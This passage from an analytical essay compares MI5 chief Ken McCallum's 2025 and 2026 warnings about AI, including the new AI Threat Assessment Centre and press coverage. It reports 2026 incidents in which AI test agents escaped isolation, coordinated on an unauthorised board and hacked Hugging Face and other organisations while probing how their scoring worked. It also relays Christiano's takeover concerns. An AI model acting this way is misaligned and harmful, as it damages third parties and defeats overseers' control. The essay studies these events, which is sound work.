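Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, does much the same job as McCallum and shared the stage with him at Stanford. In an address to the National Press Club on 24 April 2024, Burgess (2024) called AI "equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat". He had opened by saying that AI will either save humanity or destroy it, depending on whom one asks, but he did not return to the possibility that it would destroy humanity.

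All the threats Burgess went on to describe came from people. Extremists overseas had asked a commercial AI program for advice on weapons and attack planning, and had tried to get round its refusals. He expected foreign spies to tailor written approaches to each target, and foreign states to steal data to train their own AI. When he said that ASIO put "humans at the centre" of its decisions, he was promising to use AI tools in a certain way, not worrying that they might escape human control.

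Burgess also said that he wanted no new laws, powers or resources to deal with encrypted messages, but he urged technology companies to help ASIO read them when it had a warrant. McCallum made no request about AI, and he did not deny that he was making one. He may have had nothing to ask for yet.

Burgess discussed AI at some length without raising loss of control, so the job of security chief does not explain McCallum's warning. The Bletchley Declaration does not explain it either, because Australia had also signed it. The date may matter more than the country, since McCallum gave his warning eighteen months after Burgess's speech and had himself left the subject out a year earlier. The international report, RepliBench and the Apollo Research study all appeared between Burgess's speech and McCallum's warning, and Britain had its own institute running such tests.

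MI5 seems most likely to have taken up a concern that the government's AI specialists already had, once there were test results to go with it. An organisation that fears missed threats more than false alarms would have been quick to listen. One Australian speech is weak evidence for this account, which would be much less likely if MI5 had been working on the subject before 2025.

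## The following year: incidents and the October 2026 update

In his October 2025 warning, McCallum named no AI system that had evaded human control. A year later, there were several such cases. The best known began as a test and spread well beyond it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

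DT Next's *Loss of control* says the agents roamed the internet unnoticed for days before the break-in. Hugging Face reported a sophisticated attack to the FBI, and suspected something unusual because the attack did not look like the work of a criminal gang or a hostile state. Investigators of the hypothetical hospital break-in that nobody ordered would start from much the same position.

The episode gives McCallum's 2025 position some support it lacked at the time. Hugging Face reported its case to people who deal with espionage and theft, and they need to be able to recognise a runaway AI agent, if only to rule one out.

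METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. DT Next had earlier described a single agent that set out to cheat. METR's account is probably better, because METR had investigated the agents' reasoning.

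The agents evaded oversight for over a week. They also evaded control by escaping a sealed environment with no internet access, where OpenAI had meant to keep them. Because a hacking test has to let agents attack something, isolating them mattered more than any training to refuse hacking requests. DT Next reported that nobody had switched the isolation off, but that the agents found weaknesses in it that OpenAI had missed.

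Whether this was a full loss of control depends on what counts as being unable to "readily" stop a system. OpenAI didn't try to stop the attack because it didn't know the attack was happening. People appear to have regained control fairly soon after learning they had lost it, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and board member of the OpenAI Foundation, takes a darker view. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) describe the agents taking over the cluster of computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

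Those are large omissions, but Christiano has a reason to think they may not last. Current training rewards models for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. An agent strongly driven towards a high score could come to treat the person about to halt the test as another obstacle. July's events are weak evidence about whether agents would resist being halted, because nobody was trying to halt them during the attack. They are much better evidence that hundreds of agents can work together on something nobody asked for.

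In Christiano's judgement, the chance of an AI takeover is about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate goes far beyond anything McCallum has said in public.

Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, called the attack "GPT's first felony" in DT Next, though a serious crime usually requires a guilty mind and it is doubtful that the agents had one. They harmed a company while trying to work out how their test was marked, which fits fairly well with McCallum's 2025 remark that AI might cause harm without ever "meaning" it.

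### Two other sets of tests

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own systems and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. The breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

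"Misconfigured" suggests that people set up the tests incorrectly. If a model mistook a real company for part of the exercise, it was not trying to evade anyone. Oversight still failed, possibly for months. Anthropic found the breaches only when a rival's problems prompted it to look. These cases are closer to passive loss of control through poor supervision than to the evasion McCallum described.

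The AI Security Institute recorded smaller lapses in its own tests that July. Its agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8 per cent of runs, but the sample is small and the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. The institute could count the actions, so it had oversight of them, at least afterwards, but the count does not show whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop.

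None of these cases was a catastrophe. In 2025, McCallum had spoken of "potential future risks" from systems that might evade oversight and control. By August 2026, evasion of oversight, at least, had already happened.

### The speech of 13 October 2026

McCallum gave his next annual threat update at Thames House on 13 October 2026. He compared the moment to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had forced MI5 to transform itself five years into his career. "We're there again," he said, as quoted in LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026). He was talking mainly about hostile states, which now took up about as much of MI5's effort as terrorism.

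AI was more prominent than in 2025, when it was "one last risk" near the end. McCallum asked the public to help build resilience in critical infrastructure, society and technology. DV's *Yfirmaður MI5 varar við hættulegum tímum* (2026), an Icelandic report, describes all three as parts of an MI5 effort called "Protect" and places AI under technology. According to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, which summarises a Politico report, MI5 had made this work one of its main areas, alongside countering terrorists and hostile states.

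This is a sensible place for AI because protective security works even when there is no culprit, though most of what McCallum went on to say about AI did involve culprits.

He began with cyber attacks, saying that AI was "already supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", as LBC quoted him. He was claiming that AI helps both sides. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) left out the help to defenders and described AI as "supercharging" Britain's cybersecurity challenges.

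McCallum was a little firmer on terrorism than before. In 2025 he had said that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI; in 2026 he said MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This wording implies that MI5 had actual cases but leaves open whether AI helped the terrorists. He added that AI could tailor propaganda to the individual, and that drones equipped with AI gave the problem "a new twist".

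In the AI remarks that LBC and NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists* quote, he does not repeat his 2025 claim that states were using AI to manipulate elections. Asked about the 2016 Brexit referendum, he called Russian trolling comparatively unimpressive.

### Biological weapons

McCallum said that, among the misuses of AI, he would attach the "greatest weight" to its potential to "change the stakes" on biological weapons, including new ones. He prefaced this with "Not yet realised".

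McCallum told reporters that AI could give dangerous knowledge to people who lack it, particularly unsophisticated terrorists, if the safeguards on AI models fail, and that it could also generate pathogens nobody has seen before. The first danger would give more people access to an existing kind of weapon, while the second could produce a weapon for which nobody had prepared a test or a vaccine. In either case, a terrorist group might still need a laboratory and some skill, and McCallum did not say how much AI would reduce those needs.

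He did explain why the first danger worried him. He said many terrorists over the past 25 years "would dearly love" to have had chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but had not found them easy to get. Because they have the intention but lack the capability, anything that supplies the capability is alarming. Autonomous AI is nearly the reverse case, in which the capability exists but the intention is missing.

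McCallum ranked biological weapons first only among misuses of AI. In the remarks LBC reported, he did not compare them with the risks from AI itself, so the remarks are not evidence that he thought loss of control was less dangerous.

### "An actor which is smarter than we are"

McCallum then turned to the risks "posed by AI itself", which he called by the field's term, "the alignment problem". He said people had never before had to face "an actor which is smarter than we are". He called this "genuinely novel" and said it deserved the serious attention it was getting, "including in MI5". The polished wording suggests that he was reading from his script.

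McCallum's use of "actor" for AI stands out. Security officials use the word for anyone who does something hostile, and he also used it that day for people, the "low sophistication actors" who might misuse AI. In ordinary English an actor has purposes, whereas in 2025 he had spoken of "systems" and seemed to doubt that they could "mean" anything. He did say "which" rather than "who", so he was not quite describing AI as a person.

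The sentence is also more cautious than it sounds. McCallum said that humanity has no experience of facing something smarter than itself, which would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer. He did not say that AI is or will be smarter than people, but left listeners to infer that such a thing may be coming. He must also have meant humanity as a whole, because individual people are often outwitted by smarter ones, as MI5 has been.

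McCallum's description of the alignment problem is not very good. The problem is how to make an AI system do what people intend. A machine much smarter than any human would be extremely useful if it reliably did what people wanted. The danger comes from a machine that is both very capable and pursuing something else, and he left out the second condition. DT Next gives a better short account, in which someone trains an AI to do well in a test and it does so by breaking into a company that might have the answers.

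Out-thinking people is also different in kind from evading their control. A chess program can beat any human, but anyone can switch it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could evade oversight without being cleverer than humanity because nobody was watching them closely enough. The July attack therefore illustrates McCallum's 2025 warning better than his 2026 one.

### The two years compared

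| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word for the AI | "Systems" | "An actor" |
| What it might do | Evade oversight and control | Out-think people |
| When | "Future" | No time given |
| Hedges on the risk | "Potential", "may" | "Potential" |
| Why listen to him | "Tech optimist" | "Not easy to alarm" |
| Why it matters | "Reckless to ignore" | "Genuinely novel" |
| What MI5 is doing | "Thinking deeply" | "Serious attention"; a new centre |

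McCallum still spoke of "potential risks" from AI itself, but the 2026 passage, as LBC quotes it, has no equivalent of "future" or "may". This makes the later version sound bolder, though much of the difference comes from his move from a forecast about what AI systems will do, which needs a "may", to a remark about human history, which doesn't.

The quoted remarks also contain no direct equivalent of the disclaimer about Hollywood. McCallum instead cited his own experience. He said he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in 30 years at MI5 and had learned to assess them soberly. "My adrenaline thresholds are set pretty high," he added, as Khanna quoted him. This reassurance is more relevant to a judgement about danger than the one he gave in 2025, that he liked technology. But his experience is with human threats, and it is least reliable for judging a smarter actor, which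 by his own account would be something new.

He also said "These risks are real", which is much more categorical than anything in the 2025 passage on autonomous AI. LBC prints the words directly after his remarks on biological weapons. Elbalad News' *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of the Politico report, links them to terrorists' use of AI. In either context he probably meant the risks of misuse, and applying the line to the smarter actor would be a stretch.

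McCallum's 2025 warning called it "reckless" to ignore AI's potential for harm. The 2026 update was softer, saying only that the subject "deserves" the attention it already gets. McCallum had less need to insist once MI5 had results from its thinking to report.

None of the reports attributes these changes to the July attack or other incidents, and McCallum mentions neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI in the remarks that LBC and NDTV quote. He did give a reason for hurrying, but it concerns adversaries, not AI systems acting alone. According to Elbalad News, MI5 has specialist units that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years, and rapid progress in AI was shortening those timeframes. He saw it as his job to make MI5 change faster than people usually like to. This expands on his 2025 remark about capabilities powering ahead.

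### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the most concrete change, McCallum announced that MI5 would house an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), which would "separate the bluster from the realities". Khanna reports that it will produce all-source assessments, which combine every kind of available information, from secret intelligence to published research.

McCallum had dealt with hype in 2025 by promising to choose his words carefully, and in 2026 he gave a group of officials the job of identifying it. He did not say whose bluster he meant. He could have meant companies that exaggerate what their models can do, campaigners who exaggerate the danger, or people who deny there is any.

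According to UA.News, the centre will draw on the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Crime Agency, which fights serious and organised crime. LBC names the last two but not the institute. The omission matters because the institute is the only one of the three that mainly tests AI models. The other two, like MI5, mostly deal with human criminals and hackers.

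AITAC is the third such centre MI5 has set up, after those that assess terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre sets the national threat level, which rose to "severe" in April 2026, as NDTV notes. Neither LBC nor Elbalad News mentions a plan for a similar public scale for AI.

According to Elbalad News, McCallum said the centre would study emerging trends and help Britain understand and prioritise AI threats, but the government would decide how to respond. He also wanted to prevent departments from confusing people with conflicting assessments.

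There is a good case for a single assessment. If the AI Security Institute thinks loss of control could happen within three years and another department thinks it is science fiction, ministers can pick whichever view costs less to act on. But experts disagree about loss of control, and a single assessment could conceal this. AITAC could avoid the problem by reporting the range of opinion and the reasons for it, though officials trying to end confusion may find that hard.

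It is less clear how far the centre will deal with loss of control. UA.News lists terrorism, state threats and biological weapons among the centre's subjects, all of which involve people misusing AI. LBC says more broadly that the centre will assess "the potential risks posed by developing AI", which could include systems that nobody can stop. The AI Security Institute's involvement and McCallum's remark that the alignment problem was getting attention in MI5 make it likely that such systems will be included. Some of the "thinking deeply" of 2025 may have become part of AITAC, but much of the centre's time could go on terrorists who use chatbots.

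LBC, Elbalad News and UA.News don't give its staff numbers or budget, name its head, or say whether it will publish anything. Its assessments will presumably be mostly secret, since they will draw on secret intelligence, so outsiders would have little chance to check whether it had correctly separated the bluster from the realities.

### Reactions

AI received far more attention than in 2025, but most of it went to biological weapons. The Press Association's 2025 story, as The Independent ran it, was entirely about AI escaping control. Its 2026 story, as LBC ran it, opened with terrorists and bioweapons and covered the alignment problem after nearly everything else McCallum had said about AI. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) also led with bioweapons, and Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* mentioned them in the line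 below its headline.

McCallum had encouraged this by naming biological weapons as the most serious misuse. They are also much easier to picture than an actor that out-thinks humanity, and editors don't need to explain the danger to readers.

CNN's report, reprinted as Egypt Independent's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), left out the smarter actor altogether, even though AI was in the headline. One of its two writers was Paton Walsh, who had cut the key sentence about autonomous AI from his 2025 report. The 2026 report also changed the meaning of a remark about safeguards. McCallum was worried that terrorists would gain new abilities "if these guardrails do not function as intended". In CNN's version, he was worried that governments might not enact guardrails effectively. Elbalad News describes the guardrails as controls built into AI models,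 which makes better sense of "function". CNN had therefore turned a worry about engineering into one about legislation, on which McCallum usually defers to ministers.

Reuters did report the remark about a smarter actor, in the factbox that NDTV carried in full. It introduced the quotation by saying that AI "also presented a risk in itself", but McCallum had said "potential risks", so the paraphrase dropped a hedge, much as in 2025. Reuters also cut the words "including in MI5", so readers would not learn that the service itself was working on the subject.

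Some reactions were hostile. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, wrote that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie". McCallum had taken care to distance his warning from Hollywood the year before. But Adler's examples were terrorists' use of AI, drones and bioweapons, so he was mocking the part of the speech about human enemies. MI5 says it has cases of some of these threats.

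The most favourable assessment came from Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026). She said that AITAC made sense given how quickly threats were changing, and gave the example of a news programme that supporters of the Islamic State group made with an AI-generated presenter in 2024. She wrote about AI "in the hands of bad actors" and did not discuss what it might do by itself.

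Pandith's main complaint was that McCallum had said too little about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He had mentioned "polarising algorithms" that help Britain's enemies, but she thought this understated their role in radicalising the young. These algorithms are a modest, everyday example of software causing unintended harm. An algorithm that picks videos to keep a teenager watching may lead him towards extremism, although nobody at the company wants that. This is not loss of control, because the company can still change the algorithm whenever it likes.

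The question of control came up again three days after the speech, when Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reported the launch of AITAC and OpenAI's evidence to a committee of MPs about rogue AI. OpenAI told the MPs, "I cannot assure the committee," and according to the headline, more incidents might come. OpenAI was declining to promise that its own systems would stay under control, which is much closer to McCallum's 2025 warning than most of the coverage of his 2026 speech.
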